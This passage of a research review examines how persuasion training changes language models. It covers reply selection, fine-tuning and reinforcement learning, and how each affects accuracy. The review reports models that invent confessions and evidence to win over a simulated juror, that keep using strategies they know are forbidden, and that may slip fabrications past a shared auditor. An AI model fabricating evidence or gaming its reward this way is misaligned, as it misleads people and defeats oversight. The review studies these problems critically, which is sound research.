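The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced models of early 2025. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in pre-training computation, which is a useful comparison for the effects of training.

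### Imitating good conversations and selecting good replies

The second experiment tested two kinds of persuasion training on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. Both models had first received the same general training in conversation, with no emphasis on persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the other method, they used the reward model described earlier to choose among 12 candidate replies from the Llama model at every turn. They also combined the methods by using the reward model to choose among replies from a fine-tuned Llama.

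| Persuasion training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 points | 7.64 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward-model selection | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, reward-model selection added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75), more than the expected gain from a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which is compatible with no gain. Combining the two methods gave no benefit beyond the sum of their separate gains.

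The small model gained the most from selection, about 3 points, or 51%. That put it slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 points in the same experiment. But the small model needed a reward model, itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, to score a dozen replies at every turn. Running the whole system on a laptop would require a much smaller reward model, which might not predict persuasion as well.

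Imitation may have worked so poorly partly because some of the top-ranked conversations probably ranked highly by chance. Training only on successful conversations also gives a model no examples of what to avoid, whereas a reward model can learn from failed ones.

A simple calculation shows what selection depends on. Suppose that the true persuasive effects of the candidate replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with those effects. The expected advantage of the chosen reply over a random one is then

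1.63 × ρ × σ

with 12 candidates, and 1.87 × ρ × σ with 20. Going from 12 to 20 candidates raises the gain by only 15%, but halving the variation between candidates halves the gain.

Selecting replies with a reward model added less to the persuasiveness of commercial models. In the second experiment, it changed the effect of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 by an average of −0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero. In the third, with 20 candidate replies, it added 0.80 points to the effect of a group of four commercial models. The precision-weighted average across both experiments was 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' own training makes these models' replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less variation to choose from.

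They also regard the gains as a lower bound, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same strategy. If that strategy was storytelling, the reward model could pick the best story but could not switch to statistics.

The largest gain from training in these trials came from OpenAI's training rather than the researchers'. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, that are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training. The March version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August version. OpenAI has not disclosed exactly how it trained either one, so it is impossible to tell whether the gain was intended.

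### Does the number of claims explain the gain?

Arguing with facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims also tended to persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

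They consider information density a key reason some models and methods persuade better than others. They estimate that it accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested, and for 75% among commercial models.

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o fits this explanation fairly well. Averaged over the eight strategies, the March 2025 version made about 11.7 claims per conversation and the August 2024 version about 3.9. At 0.30 points each, the 7.8 extra claims would account for 2.3 points, about two thirds of the 3.50-point difference.

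Reward-model selection fits much less well. It raised the number of claims on the Llama models by 1.15 per conversation, and

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points,

which is only 15% of the 2.32 points it added. Even with the highest slope in the interval, 0.38, the extra claims would account for 0.44 points. On the commercial models in the third experiment, selection added 0.32 claims, worth about 0.10 of the 0.80 points gained. Selection did increase both persuasion and the number of claims, as the researchers report, but most of the gain must have come from something else.

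The reward model may have picked better claims rather than more claims. After each conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Selection raised this rating by 3.28 points on the Llama models. Across strategies, each point on this rating was associated with 0.40 points more persuasion, so the increase would correspond to 1.3 points, more than half of the gain in persuasion. A claim that is new to the listener, or that answers her objection, could have this effect without raising the number of claims. The rating is weaker evidence than the count, though, because people may say they learned a lot just because they changed their minds.

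The figure of 0.30 points per claim is also not a causal effect. Each model used a randomly assigned strategy, so the differences in persuasion between strategies are causal. But an instruction to tell stories changes the tone, structure and subject of a conversation as well as the number of claims. The third experiment shows how much these other differences matter.

| Strategy | Claims per conversation | Average final opinion |
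|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Free choice of all strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| No particular strategy | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Appeals to what others think | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Appeals to the listener's moral values | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| Listening first, then arguing | 2.4 | 68.2 |

Models that appealed to what others think made nearly three times as many claims as models with no strategy, but persuaded slightly less. Models using the information strategy persuaded by 2.8 points more than models with no strategy and made 17.5 more claims. That is about 0.16 points per additional claim, roughly half the overall slope. In part of the first experiment, models using the debate strategy persuaded more than those using the information strategy, with about a third fewer claims.

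The correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.76 in the preprint (interval 0.05 to 0.99) and 0.77 in the *Science* version (interval 0.09 to 0.99). The effects of the two training methods are the same in both versions.

Hackenburg and colleagues infer that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, because information plays a role in persuasion and AI can produce large amounts of it almost instantly. In 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported that AI did out-persuade expert humans in text-based dialogue. This result agrees with the prediction, but it doesn't show whether information made the AI more persuasive, or how much of that information was true.

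### What the claim audit found

Overall accuracy was 81%, but it varied widely. In the third experiment, every model was more persuasive and less accurate when it used the information strategy. Each cell below gives the average for the other seven strategies, then the figure for the information strategy.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 points |
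| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Grok-3's inaccurate claims rose from about 3.5 per conversation to about 19. About 28% of the 22 claims it added were accurate, compared with about 82% of those added by the August version of GPT-4o. These figures are estimates because they come from multiplying averages, but they are what we would expect if models run out of reliable facts. Grok-3 was also less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made far fewer claims and got more of them right. A model can therefore lose a lot of accuracy without a matching gain in persuasiveness.

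Reward-model selection had a much smaller effect on accuracy. On the Llama models, it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, with an interval from 1.31 to 3.13. At ten claims per conversation, that is one more inaccurate claim every four or five conversations, not counting the claims that selection added. Accuracy did not change significantly on the commercial models in either experiment.

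Selection doesn't change the model that writes the replies, so the Llama models could have made every inaccurate claim in the chosen replies without it. Accuracy fell because the replies with the highest predicted persuasion contained slightly more inaccurate claims than the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning does change the model, so it could lower accuracy further, and the 2.22-point fall can't be used to predict its effect.

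Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 points. Many of its training conversations came from GPT-4o, which was 85% accurate in the first experiment, compared with 74% for the large Llama model and 69% for the small one. The Llama models may have learned to make GPT-4o's more reliable kinds of claims. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, learning unfamiliar facts made a model less accurate. A developer can therefore train a model on examples of successful persuasion without making it less truthful, although in this case the training did not make it clearly more persuasive either.

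The three main comparisons of training are consistent with the general pattern that more persuasive methods are less accurate.

| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Reward-model selection on Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

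Three comparisons are too few to establish how much accuracy falls for a given gain in persuasion. The first two have fairly similar gains, but the loss of accuracy is more than five times as large in one as in the other.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The reliability of the 2.22-point fall depends on the fact-checking program. The two professionals who tested it saw no messages from the Llama models, so their work doesn't show whether the program judges messages produced with and without selection equally well.

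A small difference in how the program judges them would matter. Suppose it accepts 95% of true claims and catches 80% of false ones, as in the earlier example. A measured fall of 2.22 points would correspond to a true fall of about 3 points, because the program's errors shrink the measured difference. If selection favours plausible fabrications that the program misses more often, the true fall is larger.

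The error could also go the other way, because selected replies may contain more specific claims, which are harder to confirm in a web search. If about 75% of the claims are true, and the program accepts 92% of the true ones instead of 95%, measured accuracy drops by 2.25 points even though the models are as truthful as before. To rule this out, fact-checkers would have to examine a sample of selected and unselected replies without knowing which was which.

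Accuracy also varied between experiments for reasons unrelated to persuasion training. GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, which ran a few weeks later on the same issues. The August version of GPT-4o scored 85%, 80% and 89% in the three experiments. The model, the program or the conversations may have changed. Comparisons within an experiment avoid this problem because people were randomly assigned to conditions at the same time, but a difference of a few percentage points between models tested in different experiments means little.

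### Were the inaccurate claims doing the persuading?

In the second experiment, one group talked to a Llama-3.1-405B that was explicitly told to use fabricated information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared this group with people who talked to the same model given the ordinary instruction to argue with information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive when told to fabricate, with an interval from 1.74 points less to 0.28 points more.

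This suggests that inaccurate claims are a by-product of persuasion and not its cause, but the test is weak because the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.51 points. Conversations using the information strategy in that experiment averaged nine claims, so this is about one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations. Most people in the two groups would have seen a similar mix of true and false claims.

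The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment to see whether, for the same total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They found no such advantage. In the third experiment, with the total held constant, an additional inaccurate claim was associated with 0.30 points less persuasion. In part of the first experiment, it was associated with 3.45 points less, but that comparison included very small models, which made many errors and were probably less persuasive for other reasons too.

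The inaccurate claims could still do harm, because a person could come away with false beliefs about a policy even if those beliefs weren't what changed her mind. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, strategy, training and personal information about the listener. Opinion would move by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Each conversation would contain about 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That raises the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from roughly 0.9 to nearly 7.

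### A smaller trial with the opposite pattern

In the trial by Dalmiere and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning made the model's texts more persuasive, and preference training had no detectable further effect. They recruited 835 Americans through Prolific. Each participant read ten short texts on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and gave their opinion before and after each one. The texts were tailored to the reader's age, political views and other details, except in the neutral group.

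The three trained versions came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusals had already been removed. The researchers trained it first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on preference pairs made from the same collection of arguments. A different group of readers saw the texts from each stage.

| Source of the texts | Readers | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
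| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| Llama after training on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference training | 176 | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive arguments added 0.076, the gain of 0.30 standard deviations mentioned earlier, and preference training added 0.007, or 0.03 standard deviations. These are averages, and the effects depended on readers' initial opinions.

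Preference training had no significant effect, but the trial's results don't rule out a sizeable one. The 95% interval for its contribution, calculated from the published averages and group sizes, runs from about −0.05 to 0.06. The upper end is more than three quarters of the gain from the previous stage, which trained the model on persuasive arguments.

Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge this and say an equivalence test would be needed. In such a test, researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then try to show that the true effect is smaller. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations, the study would need about 1,700 readers in each group, nearly ten times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of success if the true effect is zero.

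The weak result for supervised fine-tuning in the British trials is more informative because those trials were much larger. The upper end of its interval was 0.69 points, less than a third of the gain from reward-model selection, so this kind of fine-tuning is unlikely to have a large benefit.

The two trials disagree less than they seem to because they measured fine-tuning against different baselines. In the British trial, the baseline model could already converse well and was instructed to persuade. In the American trial, the baseline model had learned from conspiracy websites but had not been trained in persuasive argument. This left more room for improvement, and some of the gain may have come simply from learning to argue for a position.

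The two preference methods also had little in common. The British reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations and then chose among new replies at every turn. Dalmiere and colleagues reused the arguments from the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from the pairs. If different readers rated the two arguments in a pair, some pairs may also reflect which reader was easier to persuade rather than which argument was better.

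Their training formula was a variant of DPO called identity preference optimisation (IPO). With the margin Δ from the DPO formula, the IPO loss for one pair is

L = (Δ − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ sets how closely the model stays to its frozen copy. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the IPO loss starts to rise again once the margin passes 1/(2τ). This restrains the model from drifting far on the strength of a few pairs, and it may also have limited how much the last stage could change the texts.

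The effect sizes are also hard to compare. The figure of 0.30 is in standard deviations of each reader's average change over ten questions. Averaging cancels out some of the random variation, which makes the standard deviation smaller and the effect look larger than it would on a single question. The 0.30 can't be converted into points on the British scale.

The American trial may not have been sensitive enough. GPT-4's texts moved readers no further than neutral texts did, even though they were written to persuade and took account of the reader's profile. In the first British experiment, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points without any conversation. GPT-4's texts in the American trial may have been weak, or the ten questions may have been poorly suited to detecting persuasion.

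Dalmiere and colleagues measured readers' opinions and did not check the claims in the texts. The texts written after training on persuasive arguments changed readers' opinions nearly three quarters more than those from the previous stage, but we don't know whether they contained more false or invented evidence. The British results don't answer this question, because supervised fine-tuning made those models more accurate, and they had not first been trained on conspiracy websites.

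## Training against simulated audiences

Researchers often train a persuasive model against another language model that plays the audience. Cheng and You (2025) reported in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. Reinforcement learning could also reduce accuracy more than the reply selection in the British trials did, because it changes the persuasive model itself. When Wei and colleagues trained models to prosecute old criminal cases, the models learned to invent evidence.

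### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

Wei and colleagues used 1,121 Old Bailey cases for training and kept 100 for testing. Each case had a closed evidence set, a numbered list of everything the prosecutor could use. The senders were two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror. A neutral juror started with a 50% probability that the defendant was guilty, while a stubborn one started at 10% and had instructions to change its mind reluctantly.

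The sender's prompt contained the list of evidence and the instruction "Be honest about what you present." The juror saw the background to the case and the prosecutor's arguments, but not the list of evidence. According to the juror's prompt, the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but whatever he did reveal was always true. A juror that accepts this has no reason to doubt an invented confession.

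The researchers trained the senders with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage

A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Suppose a sender argues one case four times. Three honest arguments move the juror by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fourth, with an invented confession, moves it by 0.8. The average is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the advantages are −0.7, −0.7, −0.2 and 1.7. Training then makes the invented confession more likely and the three honest arguments less likely, although all three persuaded the juror.

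### From one fabrication to six

With the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The juror starts 10% sure of guilt, so the largest possible shift is 0.9, and a shift of 0.86 leaves the juror 96% sure on average. An average that high leaves little room for any difference between strong and weak cases.

The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The paper's abstract puts the increase at "more than 4 times" for both model sizes, which is compatible if "about one" is rounded from a figure such as 1.4. The number of different misaligned strategies per game, such as misrepresenting evidence or telling the juror what to believe, rose by more than 25%, so the models mostly did more of what they had already been doing.

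In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and objected that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second round, the trained 4B model invented evidence to fill these gaps. It presented a handwritten note in which Gutteridge admitted taking the clothes and hiding them under the bed. It also described a surveillance video from a public house, which could not have existed because the court records end in 1913.

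The trained 8B model kept inventing evidence even when the juror was nearly convinced. In a forgery case, the juror was already at 0.92 before the last round, but the model cited three more items that were not on the evidence list, including testimony from a forensic document examiner. It numbered and formatted them like the real ones.

Fabrication was more common when the juror was harder to persuade. After training, 73% of games with a neutral juror contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with nearly all games with a stubborn one. A neutral juror can move by at most 0.5, and real evidence may be enough to produce most of that shift.

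These counts are probably conservative. The auditing model counts a claim as fabricated only if it adds a specific, checkable fact that is not in the evidence, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. It excludes unjustified inferences, doubtful cases and statements that something is missing from the record. The earlier claim that nobody had reported a phantom in Hammersmith would therefore not count, although Wei and colleagues use it as an example of a fabrication.

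The tendency to fabricate apparently generalized beyond the courtroom task. After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two tasks that were not part of it, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. In House Showing, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with up to five known features, such as a garage or a basement. In Nutrition Advice, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to follow advice on energy levels, using statements known to be true or false.

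### Why the reward favours fabrication

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games with the stubborn juror to find out which of 42 strategies, 31 of them legitimate, correlated with larger belief shifts. Before calculating the correlations, they removed the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and prompt, because some cases are easy to win whatever the prosecutor says and some prompts produce better arguments than others.

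Misrepresentation, false information, and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations with belief shift, and training increased them the most. Logical argument and anchoring, which gives the listener an early reference point, also correlated positively with belief shift, so the reward did not require a sender to fabricate.

These correlations do not show how much each strategy changed the juror's belief. A sender that invents a witness may also write a better-organised argument, making the invention look more effective than it was. If senders fabricate mainly when the juror resists, the correlations could instead understate the effect of fabrication. The replacement test described earlier, with real items in place of invented ones, would separate these effects.

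### Does a model recognise its own fabrications?

A model might fabricate because it ignores the list of evidence or loses track of what is on it. In the test described at the start of this report, a fabricated claim counts as deception if the sender rejects it when asked, and as hallucination if the sender accepts it.

Wei and colleagues applied this test before training, halfway through and at the end. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each sender at each stage, then showed every set of claims to the sender at all three stages. This separates a change in the claims from a change in the model's ability to judge them.

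Claims from late in training were easier for the models to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. But given the same claims, a model at a later stage accepted more of them as true. The hypothetical percentages below show how these trends can offset each other.

| Share of fabricated claims accepted as true | Asked before training | Asked after training |
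|---|---|---|
| Claims written before training | 40% | 60% |
| Claims written after training | 20% | 35% |

In this example, the model got worse at judging both sets of claims, but it accepted a slightly smaller share of its own current fabrications (35%, down from 40%) because the new ones were more obvious. Both hallucinations and deception can increase greatly even when this share is stable. If fabrications rose from one to six per game, the number counted as hallucinations would rise from 0.4 to 2.1, and the number counted as deception from 0.6 to 3.9.

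The test has two weaknesses. First, all its claims are fabricated, so a model that has become more likely to answer "true" looks the same as one that has become worse at telling true from false. Adding genuine evidence would distinguish the two. Second, the model is tested after it has written the claim. A model that rejects a claim when asked may not have used that knowledge while writing it, so "deception" here describes two inconsistent answers and does not establish an intention to mislead.

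### Guidance, clean examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent misaligned strategies without changing the reward. They listed the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt. In some versions, they also fine-tuned the sender on 614 games that contained no forbidden strategy, written either by the sender or by GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. Both measures helped at the start, but their effect faded once the sender was trained for belief change alone. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood which strategies were forbidden, but they still used those strategies in their arguments.

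The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy in a game:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies used),

plus the small bonus for correct formatting. A sender that moves the juror by 0.7 with an invented witness now earns 0.4, the same as one that moves it by 0.4 honestly. Fabrication still pays if it adds more than 0.3 to the belief shift.

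In the table, the figure for the 4B model comes before the figure for the 8B model.

| Help for the sender | Misaligned strategies, before reinforcement learning | Misaligned strategies, after penalty training | Belief shift, after penalty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | −6.2% / −13.8% | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | −19.2% / −27.2% | Similar to guidance alone | Similar to guidance alone |
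| Guidance and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% / −16.4% | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

The penalty made the senders much less likely to use misaligned strategies, but their persuasiveness also improved less. With the ordinary prompt and no penalty, the belief shifts given earlier amount to gains of about 76% and 132%, in half as many training steps. Combining guidance, clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty worked best, giving the small models a balance of persuasion and misconduct comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

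The reduction of up to 72.1% is in the number of different misaligned strategies per game, not the number of fabricated claims. Most of it came from coercive strategies, such as dictating the verdict, and the penalty had less effect on distortive ones, which include fabrication. This may be partly because the penalty treats false information as one strategy, so a sender loses 0.3 whether it invents one witness or six. Penalizing each fabricated claim would remove this loophole, but Wei and colleagues did not test that.

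They tested whether a model that could recognise fabrications would stop producing them. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the senders to label statements about each case as true or false. The false statements included the senders' own fabrications and real evidence with one detail changed. The true ones included paraphrases, so that the models could not rely on length or style. The senders became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but used almost as many misaligned strategies per game as before. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies but did not make the models significantly better at spotting fabrications.

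This result suggests that hallucination was not the main obstacle to honest persuasion. If the senders had fabricated only because they couldn't recognise unsupported claims, the extra training should have helped a lot. The training may still have reduced the number of fabricated claims in each game, but the measure wouldn't show this because it counts false information only once per game.

Like the penalty, F-DPO changes what the training rewards, by building factuality into preference training. The penalty is easier to apply in a courtroom game because the auditor has the complete list of evidence.

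### One model as juror and auditor

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both the juror and the auditor, which identified misaligned strategies and extracted fabricated claims. The auditor has access to evidence that the juror lacks, so it can catch fabrications that fooled the juror. But both roles may share weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept an invented detail that resembles a real one. This problem is greater during penalty training, which rewards the sender for convincing the juror and for avoiding detection by the same model. Some of the measured improvement could come from fabrications that the auditor misses.

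Wei and colleagues had doctoral students in computer science review the auditor model's verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.81. This agreement is high, but seeing the verdicts may have influenced the students. The sample also came only from untrained models and models trained with the penalty. It included none of the models trained for belief change alone, which had the largest increase in fabrication.

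Two further checks make it less likely that the results depend on one pair of models. Qwen3-14B, a larger sender, showed a similar pattern, and the remedies ranked similarly when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another developer, played the juror. The human review and the change of juror make the basic finding fairly secure. How much the penalty helps is less certain, because no independent auditor checked it.

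### Sales, elections and social media

Companies and politicians compete for an audience, unlike the single persuader in the courtroom study. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, each of whom explained their thoughts and chose a version. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the winning versions and, in a second method, to predict the audience's thoughts as well.

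The abstract reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 188.6% is a relative increase from a low starting point. The rates below are the share of messages that GPT-4o, used as the checker, flagged as false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on audience thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
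| Sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Qwen's disinformation rate on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about 3 more posts in every 100. On the same task, Llama's disinformation rate fell by up to 29%, although its posts became more popular. When Qwen trained on winning sales pitches, its misleading pitches increased by 57%, from about 9 to 15 across 1,024 test products, and its win rate barely changed.

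The abstract also pairs figures from different models, putting Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation. Llama's own disinformation rate rose by 26.2%, so the correct pairing would not have weakened the argument, but the published pairs do not show how much honesty a model loses for a given gain in success.

Some of the flagged messages included specific details that their sources did not support. A pitch for a watch case claimed it was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing in Quetta gave a death toll of 80, while the article reported at least 78. The checker treats these errors alike, although the silicone claim is more clearly a fabrication than the death toll, which could be careless rounding.

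To test the checker, the researchers labelled ten flagged and ten unflagged messages for each type of problem, and their labels mostly agreed with the checker's. Ten unflagged messages are too few to detect an error rate of 1% or 2%, and some of the rates in the table are no larger than that.

The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with age, income and other demographic facts, the trained models still won more often, and misleading sales pitches rose by 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% in one of the four combinations of model and method and fell in the other three. El and Zou accept that the effect on disinformation is sensitive to the audience, and suggest that real people might penalise invented details because they can draw on outside knowledge.

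False claims increased less, and less consistently, in these experiments than in the courtroom study. The training was also gentler, since the models imitated winning messages once instead of repeatedly searching for whatever earned the most reward, and nobody told the audience that every fact was true.

### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

The reward in the courtroom game pays for any movement towards a guilty verdict. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, who created the House Showing and Nutrition Advice tasks, measure whether the listener moves towards the truth or away from it. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

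M = (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖) / n,

where φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, b_0 and b_n are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and n is the number of messages from the persuader. The double bars add up the gaps between belief and truth.

Suppose a house has a back garden but no garage, and a buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about each. The total gap between her beliefs and the truth is 1. If the seller raises her belief in a garage to 0.9 over four messages, the gap grows to 1.4 and M is 0.1. If the seller instead raises her belief in the garden to 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.6 and M is −0.1. The measure can also detect a seller who misleads her without making a false statement, for example by talking about "plenty of room for your cars".

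Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the total change in belief regardless of direction, and 0.61 with the number of messages with false information. Sixty conversations may be too few to establish that 0.79 is better than 0.74. Belief misalignment's advantage over counting falsehoods is clearer, and suggests that people judge deception partly by its effect on the listener.

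Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to sell houses, penalizing it for belief misalignment. The headline reduction of 77.6% is relative to the standard instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 8B, untuned | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
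| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper describes this as a reduction without significant sacrifice in performance, but success fell by about a quarter. The same measure was used for both training and testing, so an independent check would be useful here too. The model trained on filtered conversations kept its success rate and misled the buyer much less than before, so clean examples can help when no further training follows. In the courtroom study, their effect faded because the sender was then trained only to persuade.

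Telling a model to be truthful gave mixed results. With such a prompt, the score of an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose from 0.67 to 0.75, while that of Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

The penalty and the closed evidence set both need a list of true facts. The researchers have one for an imaginary house, but a developer of a general assistant has none for most conversations. Both methods are easiest to use in products with a limited catalogue, such as a shop assistant that should claim nothing beyond the product database.

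### Persuasion that spreads beyond its training data

*Emergent Persuasion* tests whether careful selection of training data keeps persuasion within limits, though it doesn't use a simulated audience to reward the model during training. The researchers started with 1,294 arguments on 56 uncontroversial claims, removed all 280 that were deliberately deceptive, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. They then had the model talk to simulated users who doubted a claim, without telling it to persuade them.

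The model became more likely to argue for the claim in most categories. Attempts rose from 59% to 72% on harmless matters of opinion, from 25% to 33% on claims that favoured undermining human control, and from 0% to 4% on plainly harmful claims. They barely changed on controversial subjects, at 77%. The largest increase was on conspiracy theories. This increase matters most for fabrication because a model that argues for a false theory has few real facts to use, though the study did not check the evidence the model gave.

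Fine-tuning on stereotypically evil replies had a larger effect. Attempts to persuade people of conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 70%, while attempts to persuade them of true, harmless claims fell from 91% to 6%. Pushing the model's activations towards an evil, flattering or hallucinating character, without retraining it, had no consistent effect.

The study counted attempts, as judged by a language model, and did not measure whether they succeeded. It covered only one small model and one persuasion dataset. It still gives developers a reason to test a persuasive model on subjects outside its training data, even if they have removed every false argument from that data.

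### How well simulated receivers predict people

Language models can be poor stand-ins for people because bad arguments easily persuade them. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o initially answered 56% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 27% after three turns of misleading persuasion. Persuasion toward the correct answer raised its score to 94%. *Learning to persuade exposes how easily llms abandon correct beliefs* (Bozdag and colleagues, August 2026) describes a similar weakness in its title. A persuader trained against such a model can earn a high reward with arguments that would fail on a well-informed person.

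The choice of receiver can change how persuaders rank. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compared six persuaders, including a naive one that used trivial arguments. The naive persuader came second with one ordinary language model as the receiver and first with another, but last with a receiver that tracked its beliefs in a network of probabilities. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, so a result from one receiver may not hold for a stronger one.

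Success with several receivers doesn't solve this problem if they are all language models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained persuaders by measuring the receiver's belief during the conversation as well as at the end. The resulting models were more persuasive than those trained on the final outcome alone, including with receivers not used in training. But Chen and colleagues found that models share errors about which arguments convince people. A persuader can therefore succeed with every available model by exploiting one of those errors.

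One way to make a receiver more realistic is to fit it to human decisions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) did this with 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey. It used a model of how people combine evidence with what they already believe, which can be written as

final odds = (strength of evidence)ᵃ × (initial odds)ᵇ.

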